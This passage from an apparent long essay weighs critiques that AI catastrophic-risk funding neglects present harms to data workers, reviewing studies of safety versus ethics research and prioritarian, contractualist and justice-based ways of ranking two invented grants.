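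The strongest evidence on the other side is that people worried about catastrophe have asked for restrictions that would cost AI companies money. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill on catastrophic harm that a group concerned with extinction had helped to sponsor. Better pay for OpenAI's labellers would have cost the company far less than going six months without training a better model. A company choosing its moral priorities to protect its profits would therefore do better to focus on labour conditions than on restricting its models.

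That comparison doesn't fully answer the charge. Musk signed the letter in the month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, and a pause can help a latecomer catch up. Companies can also praise concern about extinction without giving anything up, while opposing laws based on it. If so, the talk could serve their interests even though the policies wouldn't. To settle the matter, researchers would have to look at what funders and companies do when the argument for catastrophic-risk work conflicts with their own interests.

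| Case to examine | If the ranking lasts because it serves funders | If it lasts because people find it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| A grantee recommends limits that would cut AI profits | Its funding tends to fall | Its funding doesn't depend on this |
| Some donors own AI shares and others don't | They support different policies even when they agree about the risk | Similar estimates lead to similar grants |
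| New evidence shows that the risk is much lower | Spending stays high | Spending falls |

Grant records, share ownership and internal correspondence would help test the critics' claim. None of the critics discussed here has made comparisons using such evidence, so the claim remains a plausible hypothesis about some of the movement's success.

The best-known philosophical defence of effective altruism, Chappell's *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), doesn't address this objection. Chappell sets aside what actual effective altruists are like as a sociological question of limited philosophical interest, and asks whether some version of their project is worth pursuing. Srinivasan already concedes a good deal on that question in her review, where she grants that effective altruism has no principled commitment to capitalism and could in theory support a revolution against it. The two philosophers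 are largely arguing about different things, so Chappell could be right that the principle is sound and Srinivasan could also be right that rich people have found a comfortable way of applying it.

### What analysts can't measure

Crary's claim about knowledge has two stages. The first is that effective altruists suffer from "measurability bias". Their methods work best for the short-term effects of single actions, so they undervalue people acting together to change a political system. Crary's example is Animal Charity Evaluators. Of the eight farmed-animal charities it recommended in 2019, six worked mainly on improving conditions within industrial farming. It said it was more confident in its assessments of that work's short-term impact than in those of the long-term impact of changing the system.

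Chappell replies that anyone trying to do the most good should correct a harmful bias towards the measurable. He adds that effective altruists already fund projects to prevent extinction because they judge them good bets, even though nobody can measure their value. He asks why critics think racism is impossible to estimate when people are willing to estimate the value of the whole human future. This is a good reply for AI, because measurability bias might explain a preference for bed nets over political campaigns, but not a preference for Grant B, which changes the chance of something that has never happened by one in ten million.

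Srinivasan's worry, almost the opposite of Crary's, is that people can get exactly the answer they want from the model once its figures are uncertain enough. The two criticisms are compatible if funders accept rough guesses in favour of work on catastrophic risk but demand proof in favour of political change. The remedy is to accept rough guesses for both. In the invented example, data workers stood to lose 500,000 healthy years. A $1 million campaign for binding rules on data work would match Grant B's 32,000 years if it had a 6.4% chance of preventing the whole loss. That chance may be optimistic, but it is no more speculative than Grant B's own figure.

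Counting future people makes Grant B worth 4 billion healthy years, or 8,000 times as much as a campaign certain to succeed completely. The campaign for political change would therefore rank below Grant B even if analysts had measured the campaign's benefits perfectly.

Chappell also argues that critics who think effective altruists neglect systemic change face a dilemma. If the evidence as a whole shows that trying to change the system is a better bet than the alternatives, effective altruist principles support it. If the evidence doesn't show this, the critics have no basis for saying it would be better. The evidence includes history as well as controlled trials, so the record of the civil rights movement would count in favour of similar activism today.

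In the second stage of the argument, Crary rejects the standard that the dilemma assumes. Effective altruists try to judge from no particular point of view, which Crary calls a "god's eye" morality. Drawing on the mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosophers G.E.M. Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, Crary argues that some values are real features of the world that only people with the right sensitivity to a situation can see. Acting well means responding to what the situation calls for, which is sometimes helping people and sometimes giving them what they are owed even though someone else would gain more. On this view, no single scale of "most good" covers both paying a debt and giving the money to charity, so a person who rightly pays the debt hasn't produced a slightly worse outcome.

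This helps explain why accounts like Michael Geoffrey Asia's matter. But an analyst who heard how the work damaged his marriage could add that harm to the estimate, so his story shows only that estimates need better testimony. Crary makes a deeper claim, that some of what matters can't be measured on a common scale at all. This leaves a funder with $1 million and two good causes without a method for choosing between them. Crary could answer that moral life doesn't supply one, but the funder will still choose, and two sensitive people may choose differently.

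Refusing to compare also leaves somebody without help. Chappell discusses Mark Goldring, then chief executive of Oxfam GB, who said the charity shouldn't work only in countries where schooling is cheap, because that would abandon children in places like South Sudan. Chappell supposes that the same money could educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children out of school, and he argues that individuals matter, not whether every group gets a share. This example is easier than the choice between the two grants, because every child would gain much the same thing, but it shows that the critics' priorities rest on values too. Someone who puts data workers first because they are a neglected group has to justify that to people outside the group with equal or greater needs.

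Chappell offers a compromise in which people meet their special obligations first, provided these are limited, and then do as much good as they can with what remains. He is drawn to the stricter view that helping people more is always better. The compromise would put a developer's obligations to its workers first, but it wouldn't change the ranking of a donor with no connection to those workers, and Crary and Chappell still disagree sharply on that point.

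### Who stands for humanity

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro develop the claim about knowledge differently, drawing on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, prosperous man, as if he represented all human beings. Colonisers used this picture to cast Black and Indigenous people as less than human and to justify slavery and conquest. Silva and Oduro argue that whoever defines the field of AI safety similarly decides whose wellbeing stands for everyone's, and therefore whose harms count as catastrophe and whose count merely as bias.

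They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, who told Rolling Stone that superintelligent machines were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Wynter's theory isn't needed to explain this remark, because extinction would kill every Black person along with everyone else, so someone who counted all lives equally could say the same thing. Disagreeing with Hinton requires an argument about how likely extinction is, or about whether harms to different people can be added together.

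Wynter's idea is more useful for harms well short of extinction. Most company frameworks have a trigger for a serious cyberattack but none for software that systematically gives Black patients less care, even if it is used across a whole health system. Size alone can't explain that difference, since the frameworks exclude the second harm before anyone has estimated its size. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They may be right, but their study of research papers can't prove it because they didn't measure severity. Companies may also leave out discrimination because the law already forbids it, or because they find it harder to define a threshold for it.

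### Effects on public concern

The claim about effect is the easiest to test, but "attention" can mean public concern, research topics or funding, and any of these can change without the others.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate social harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them much more from the start.

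This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure to such stories, since the participants only read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards. And while people can worry about one thing without worrying less about another, conference places and foundation money are limited.

### Effects on research

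The fullest evidence on research comes from Silva and Oduro, who studied 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics and society. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A later version of the model then examined the 8,374 papers classified as ethics or safety, removed those that mentioned the concern only in passing, and recorded the papers' topics, methods and the harms they mentioned. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

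| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

The number of safety papers grew very quickly and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025. But ethics also gained share, because the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the total number of papers didn't quite triple. These figures give no sign that safety displaced ethics, though ethics might have grown even faster without it. Only a study of individual researchers could show whether people who would have worked on discrimination or labour moved to safety. If most safety researchers came from general machine learning, the growth of safety drew few people away from ethics.

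Most of the new work was not directly about catastrophe either. Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers: working out how models process information, attacking them to find weaknesses, and training them to behave as intended. Another 28 papers, or 1.3%, covered control of untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The count understates the field's interest in catastrophe because it gives each paper one main topic, and concern about catastrophe may ultimately motivate research on how models work. It also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports.

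Data workers get little more attention from researchers who study ethics. Silva and Oduro's model identified "labor and data work" as the main topic of 58 ethics papers over six years, or 1.4% of the total, compared with 42% for fairness and discrimination and 23% for privacy and surveillance. If a funder moved money from AI safety to AI ethics and researchers chose their topics in the same proportions, very little of that money would go towards production harms.

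In the study, 11% of safety abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Much of this gap follows from the definitions. The model's instructions defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so most ethics papers were bound to mention such harm. The instructions also excluded catastrophic risk alone, and harmful content in general, from harm to people. A paper on preventing an AI-assisted pandemic could therefore be counted among the 89% of safety papers that mention no such harm. Less predictably, 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind, which suggests that much of the field has become quite technical.

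Definitions also affect the count of safety papers. *Mind the Gap!* (2026), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, defines safety more broadly, to include making ordinary models more robust. When Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications, their own model gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics but only 27% of those they had called safety. It put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. Under a broader definition, safety would have overtaken ethics no later than 2025, and its growth would probably look less sudden because research on robustness was already common in 2020.

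Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because it matches the one companies use to decide when to act. They acknowledge that it partly determines one of their results. It classes papers on social bias in language models as ethics papers unless they mainly treat bias as a safety problem, which helps explain why only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. So they also recorded the words that authors used for racial harm in every class of paper. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in the language of safety. Even papers finding that toxicity filters or alignment training hurt speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, though the harm came from attempts to make AI safer.

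Relying on abstracts is another limit, because authors use them to advertise their main contribution and a paper may discuss race or labour at length without mentioning it there. To check the coding, Silva and Oduro had a second model from another family label a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned social harm, well above chance. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was central enough to keep a paper, but this is less impressive because most papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by chance. One of the researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96. Nobody checked for cases where both models made the same mistake.

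In their main study, Roytburg and Miller examine who works with whom. In a network built from 6,442 papers, more than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. A finding about biased toxicity filters may therefore be slow to reach the people who build them. Such delays are a real drawback of dividing the field, but they are a separate problem from diverted effort. Co-authorship data can't show what either group would have studied if the other hadn't existed.

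### Effects on money and policy

Comparing spending would be the most direct test, since the choice between Grant A and Grant B is about money, but reliable current figures for the whole field don't seem to exist. Developers don't generally publish separate budgets for safety and ethics, and much of their spending has several purposes. For example, stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon protects the public, the product and the company's reputation. Totals for charitable grants are easier to compile, but they leave out company and government spending and depend on the same disputed definitions as the paper counts.

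Even reliable spending totals wouldn't prove that AI safety had diverted money from data workers. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million on AI safety and nothing on data workers. If it would otherwise have bought bed nets, the workers have lost nothing. If it had planned to support labour rights in the technology industry, they could have lost the whole $100 million. Critics need evidence of what particular donors gave up, such as a programme that closed when a safety programme opened.

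Silva and Oduro's claim that AI safety has shifted political attention in the United States and abroad has the same gap. They cite recent laws in California and New York aimed at the most advanced models, which show that legislators care about catastrophe. But a count of conference papers can't show whether legislators would otherwise have spent the time on discrimination or labour.

### Whether AI safety should mean preventing catastrophe

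In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining the field by catastrophe is not a neutral choice. Many researchers, if asked, would say that AI safety aims to prevent harm from AI. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice these researchers often treat it as mainly about catastrophes from future systems, and so treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. If the name "AI safety" attracts money and invitations to advise governments, it matters who may use it.

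Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that a project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing or deploying AI. They compare this definition with the catastrophic one on two tests.

One test of a definition of AI safety is whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common. A definition based on catastrophe does poorly on this test because it separates research that belongs together. Most technical safety research involves experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Some imagined catastrophes, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are also larger versions of problems that scholars of social harm already study.

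The second test is whether using the definition would reduce harm. If researchers and governments organised the field around catastrophe, they would automatically give low priority to work on other harms and leave out the people who know most about those harms. Two teams might run the same experiments on a current model, but only the one that connected its results to future catastrophe would count as doing safety research. Companies could also use the narrow definition for "safety-washing", talking about remote dangers while resisting effective regulation.

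Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want both kinds of research at the same conferences, and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams in AI laboratories. With such a merger, researchers might catch problems earlier, such as the toxicity filters that hurt speakers of African American English.

Their second test is less decisive than it looks because it compares a field that always backs the most effective projects with one that does so only within a restricted area, and the first is bound to win. Real institutions have limited expertise, and specialising can help. A hospital with a separate cancer department hasn't decided that heart disease is unimportant. The catastrophic definition does the most damage when a group that specialises in catastrophe claims to speak for AI safety as a whole, especially to governments.

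A field with a wider scope must still decide which projects come first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rank them by how much harm each could be expected to prevent, much as effective altruists do. They stress that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic advantage, and would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect it doesn't, but offer no figures.

The wider definition does include production harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that evaluating a model's safety might include assessing harm to the workers who processed its data, so a laboratory's safety team might also have to examine its contractors. But they place justice for people whom AI has already harmed largely outside the field, because such justice aims at accountability rather than at preventing further harm. On this definition, improving conditions for next year's data workers would count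 as AI safety, but compensating a moderator who already has PTSD would count only if the prospect of paying made companies more careful.

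## Ways of setting priorities that take account of justice

Philosophers and grant-makers have suggested several alternatives to ranking AI harms by total expected impact. Some change how the calculation counts benefits, while others limit which decisions it is used for.

### Extra weight for the worst off

Prioritarianism is the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Derek Parfit made it famous in a 1991 lecture with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent can move to a city, where a seriously ill child could get treatment, or to a suburb, which would be better for a healthy sibling. In Parfit's numbers, the city gives the healthy child a well-being of 20 and the ill child 10, while the suburb gives them 25 and 9. The city is better for the ill child even though total well-being is higher in the suburb.

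Prioritarians can favour the city because they transform each person's wellbeing before adding it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), an outcome's score is

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

Here w₁ is the first person's lifetime wellbeing, N is the number of people, and g is a function that always rises but gets flatter as wellbeing increases. The choice of g can change the ranking. The suburb still ranks higher if g(w) is the square root of w, but the city ranks slightly higher if g(w) is −1/w, which curves more sharply.

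*Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) describes a common version in which a small gain counts K^γ times as much for one person as for somebody K times as well off. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much inequality matters, and −1/w is the case where γ is 2. For Grant A to win, a year gained by a worker must count more than 64 times as much as a year gained by an average person. If γ is 2, the average person would have to be more than eight times as well off as the worker.

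Health economists have asked the public how much extra weight the worst off should get. McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, reviewed 15 British studies, and most of the weights they report are between one and ten. One English survey implied a weight of about seven for the poorest fifth of society, who could expect 62 years in full health, compared with 74 for the richest fifth. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* reports a weight between six and seven. When British researchers asked about groups without calling them rich or poor, the weights were mostly below four.

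A few estimates exceed 64. McNamara and colleagues calculate a weight of 166 by applying one study's γ to a wider gap in health than that study asked about. Its participants' answers implied weights of only 6.8 to 9.94. Another study's estimates range from 6.8 to infinity. The weights also depend on how researchers measure health. In *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, the same γ of 10 produces weights from 4.79 to 21.69 for the most deprived group.

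Official weights are much lower. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the health service should fund, normally multiplies health gains by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions, as *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Newborn Screening for Metachromatic Leukodystrophy* explains. NICE can use a weight of up to three for very large gains from treatments for very rare diseases, according to *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs*. Norway will pay up to three times as much for the same health gain when a condition is severe, a policy that *Cost-effectiveness analysis of locking nail compared with locking plate* applies to surgery for broken arms.

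With a γ of about 11, close to the English survey's figure, the weight would reach 64 if the average person were only 1.46 times as well off as a worker. But Grant A still might not come first, because Grant B gives everyone alive about the same small benefit, including people in desperate need. If more than one in 64 people are at least as badly off as the workers, the benefit to them alone outweighs everything Grant A does, however much priority the worst off receive. One in 64 is 125 million people, and several times that number live in extreme poverty. Trauma may leave some workers worse off than many of the very poor, but critics would have to show that the workers are worse off than almost everybody else in the world.

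The result also depends on how prioritarians handle risk. The ex ante version applies g to each person's expected wellbeing. The ex post version applies g to people's wellbeing in each possible outcome and then averages the results. Suppose we measure wellbeing in years of healthy life and γ is 2. A worker has 60 healthy years with trauma and 65 after recovery, and nobody recovers without treatment. A typical person has 70 healthy years, or 30 if a catastrophe happens. The ex ante version cuts Grant B's lead from 64 to about 55, while the ex post version raises it to about 119, because by this measure someone who dies at 30 has a much worse life than a worker with 60 healthy years. These figures leave out poverty, which would help Grant A, but they show that priority for the worst off doesn't automatically favour the workers.

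Giving the worst off absolute priority can mean forgoing much larger benefits to people who are only slightly better off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darsh has a serious chronic illness and occasional headaches, and thousands of other people have only the illness. A pill could either stop Darsh's headaches getting slightly worse or cure all the others. Absolute priority requires using it on Darsh's headaches, because Darsh is the worst off.

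Prioritarians who expect future people to be better off than people now can also give them less weight. If future people were ten times as well off and γ were 2, each year of their lives would count a hundredth as much, and Grant B's lead would fall from about 8 million to about 80,000. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the case for strong longtermism holds even if we give priority to the worse off, and on these figures it easily does.

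### Claims met per dollar

A rescuer can decide whom to help by comparing individual claims, but a funder also has to consider what the help costs. Rethink Priorities suggests that contractualists could maximise the "relevant strength-weighted moral claims" that each dollar meets, reducing each claim by the chance that the money won't help that person. Cost matters because many people are about equally badly off. A funder who could have helped one more of them with the same money would struggle to justify that choice to the person left out.

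Counting claims per dollar improves on non-aggregation, which always satisfies the strongest claim. Non-aggregation would put one patient with a fatal disease ahead of Grant A's 200 workers even if her treatment cost the whole $1 million. Counting claims per dollar would favour the workers, provided that their claims are large enough to count beside hers.

Grant B still ranks above Grant A if claims to two minutes of expected life count as "relevant", but below it if they don't.

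The main drawback is that a small change in the cut-off can completely change the ranking. If saving a child's life costs $5,000 and adds 60 years, $1 million of bed nets would protect 12,000 years of life, but each child's claim to a net is worth only about 22 days. Nets score 24 times as high as Grant A if claims of that size count, and zero if they don't.

A funder could avoid a cut-off by giving strong claims more than proportional weight. If it raised each claim to the power of about 1.31 before adding them up, the two grants would tie, and any higher power would favour Grant A. But this method would undervalue prevention. If the funder squared each claim, rescuing one person from certain death would count as much as raising 10,000 people's chances of survival by one percentage point each, which would save about 100 lives.

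### Effective justice

Another option is to aim at justice directly. Crisp and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Justice*, imagine a movement that would promote justice as efficiently as effective altruists try to promote wellbeing. Its members would believe that they have a reason to promote justice for everyone, and more reason the more justice they can achieve.

This requires comparing the sizes of injustices. Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer think people already do so when they consider how many people an act wrongs and how strong each victim's claim is. For example, breaking very serious promises to ten people is a greater injustice than breaking moderately serious ones to two. Institutions and the distribution of resources in a society can also be more or less unjust. Someone with $60,000 to spend on justice in education could pay a poorer American student's fees at an elite university, or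 help Oxfam build schools for hundreds of girls in developing countries. Crisp and Pummer think the schools are the better choice on grounds of justice.

Grant A would do well by this standard if companies wronged the workers it treats. Grant B would score nothing if the catastrophe would be pure bad luck, but it would score something if companies would cause it by taking reckless risks for profit. If an analyst measured each injustice by the healthy years lost to it, Grant B would beat Grant A if there were more than a one-in-64 chance that the catastrophe would be an injustice. Critics who believe AI companies are behaving recklessly would find it hard to argue that the chance is that low.

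Data workers would also have to compete with victims of other injustices. Crisp and Pummer mention a charity, Living Goods, that can help a disadvantaged Ugandan woman become a community health worker for $1,500. Grant A's $1 million would treat 200 data workers, but it could help more than 600 women in this way. Even among projects for data workers, therapy might not come first, because a successful lawsuit could also make the company pay what it owes.

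There may also be several kinds of justice with no common scale. Crisp and Pummer give the example of a donation that makes the distribution of wealth fairer but reinforces an unjust economic system. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) proposes four separate tests of whether poorer countries get a fair share in AI: who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether countries gain the capacity to develop AI themselves. Treating workers in Nairobi would help with the burdens but give Kenya no voice in setting standards. A funder could use the tests to describe that difference, but would still have to decide how much each test matters.

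Injustices may not simply add up, either. Crisp and Pummer imagine somebody harming one child by 10 units to benefit another by 20, and then doing the reverse. Each act may be unjust, but together they leave both children 10 units better off. A funder who counted each act separately could record two injustices even though the children might not see any.

### Duties that developers meet first

Crisp and Pummer describe effective altruism as doing the most good "without violating any side constraints there might be". A side constraint limits what people may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. On this approach, a developer first pays what it owes to workers it has harmed or exploited, and only then ranks uses for the rest of its money.

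OpenAI's contracts with Sama give some idea of the cost. Paying the labellers an extra $5 an hour would have cost $80,000, and treating all three dozen or so of them at Grant A's invented price of $5,000 each would have cost another $180,000. The total of $260,000 is more than the contracts were worth, so it would have seemed large to a manager buying labels. For a developer that spent $100 million a year, however, it would be about 0.26% of the budget. If treatment cost ten times as much, the total would still be less than 2%.

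Raising pay for a larger workforce would cost more, but clients could share the cost. A raise of $100 a month for 3,000 people, roughly the size of Sama's workforce in Kenya, would cost $3.6 million a year before taxes and other employment costs.

The developer can meet these duties without cutting safety spending if it takes the money from profits, marketing or computing power. But moving $260,000 out of safety research as effective as Grant B would give up 8,320 expected healthy years, while treating 36 workers would restore about 90 and the higher wages would bring further benefits. Someone ranking by total impact would keep the money in research. Under a side constraint, the developer may not fund even excellent research with money it owes to its workers.

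A small safety nonprofit may have nowhere else to find the money, and $260,000 would be more than a quarter of a $1 million budget. It could still avoid most of the conflict by ordering fewer labels and including fair pay and care in their price. That wouldn't help with compensation it already owed for past work.

Fixed limits also need exceptions for emergencies, as the Window/Agony case showed. But a company that believes its work could save humanity may be tempted to treat too many situations as emergencies, so someone outside the company should decide when an exception applies.

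This approach leaves the ranking unchanged for a donor with no connection to the workers. It makes the workers less dependent on such donors, but only if developers pay.

### Splitting a budget between moral views

A funder who is unsure which moral theory is right might divide the money between theories. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant call the simplest method Proportionality. Someone who is x% confident in a theory spends x% of the available resources as that theory recommends. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd gives the example of a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings and is 60% confident in a theory that strongly favours global health charities. Under Proportionality, those charities would get 60% of her donations.

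Suppose a funder is 70% confident in full aggregation and 30% confident in limited aggregation. It would give $700,000 to Grant B's research and $300,000 to Grant A's workers. If the benefits shrink in proportion to the money, the research protects 22,400 expected healthy years and the treatment restores 150. By the standard of full aggregation, the split is 9,450 healthy years worse than giving everything to Grant B.

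Splitting the budget prevents a theory that the funder barely believes from determining where all the money goes. If the funder instead averages the two theories' scores, weighted by confidence, the theory with the largest numbers tends to determine the result. Suppose a funder is 99% confident in limited aggregation, which gives Grant A 500 years and Grant B nothing, and 1% confident in strong longtermism, which gives Grant B 4 billion. Grant B's average score is then 80,000 times Grant A's.

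Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has defended a similar practice, which it calls worldview diversification. It argues that people with different values would probably agree to some form of diversification if they didn't know which of them would end up with the most money. Working in many causes also lets its staff develop expertise that would be useful if its views changed. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently in line with Proportionality.

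However, Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that giving each worldview a separate budget can leave a funder with inconsistent relative values and make it miss changes that would be better by every worldview's standards. In the invented example, the funder pays about $31 for each healthy year through Grant B and $2,000 through Grant A. The funder can defend that gap by saying that the two theories differ on what is valuable, but it is harder to defend missing an option that is better than the split under both theories.

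Suppose a campaign for independent audits of AI companies would cover both working conditions and dangerous models. Someone who favours Grant A gives 100 points to spending the full $1 million on that grant and 80 to spending it on the campaign. Someone who favours Grant B gives Grant B 100 and the campaign 80. Dividing the money equally between the two grants gives each side 50 points, while spending it all on the campaign gives each side 80.

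Kaczmarek and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Jane is undecided between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. Buying malaria nets would be better according to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore propose a method based on bargaining, in which each theory has an imaginary representative who takes the others' preferences into account. Proportionality also gives no answer when a choice can't be divided, such as whether to release a dangerous model.

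### Whether the repairs give too much away

The table compares the five approaches. It assumes that a donor with no connection to the workers otherwise ranks by total impact.

| Rule | Result for Grants A and B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for the worst off | B, unless a worker's year counts more than 64 times as much | A weight that steep could sacrifice large benefits to others |
| Strength-weighted claims per dollar | A if tiny claims don't count, otherwise B | A small change in the cut-off can reverse the ranking |
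| Effective justice | A if catastrophe would be bad luck, B if it is likely enough to be an injustice | Different kinds of injustice may have no common scale |
| Duties as fixed limits | Developers pay workers first; unconnected donors choose B | Developers may lose useful research and must allow for emergencies |
| Splitting by confidence | Some money for each | The funder may miss options that every view prefers |

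People who rank causes by expected impact can reply that most of these approaches use their method. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off, counts claims per dollar or pursues effective justice still estimates what each grant would achieve and picks the one with the highest score. A funder who splits a budget can do the same within each share, and a developer can do it with whatever remains after paying its workers. Adler and Treich say that anyone who favours a particular tool for evaluating policy is making a moral commitment. If so, someone who chooses different weights is still doing a calculation, but with different moral commitments built into it.

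Critics can answer that giving a harm more weight still lets a developer offset it by paying for benefits to other people. Suppose a developer's labelling work traumatised 100 people and cost them 500 healthy years. On the original formula, the developer could make up for this by giving $15,625 to research as effective as Grant B, or about $156 for each injured worker. Making the workers' years count ten times as much would raise the payment to $156,250, but the workers still wouldn't receive any of it. Most people would think the developer had wronged the workers however much it gave to research.

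Refusing to weigh such wrongs against other harms is harder to justify for a donor who didn't cause them. If the donor chooses Grant A, other people lose 64 expected healthy years for every year the workers gain, whether or not the donor compares the two. Crisp and Pummer allow for this difference between causing an injustice and failing to prevent one. They suggest that a person may have a strict duty not to steal purses without having an equally strict duty to stop others from stealing them.
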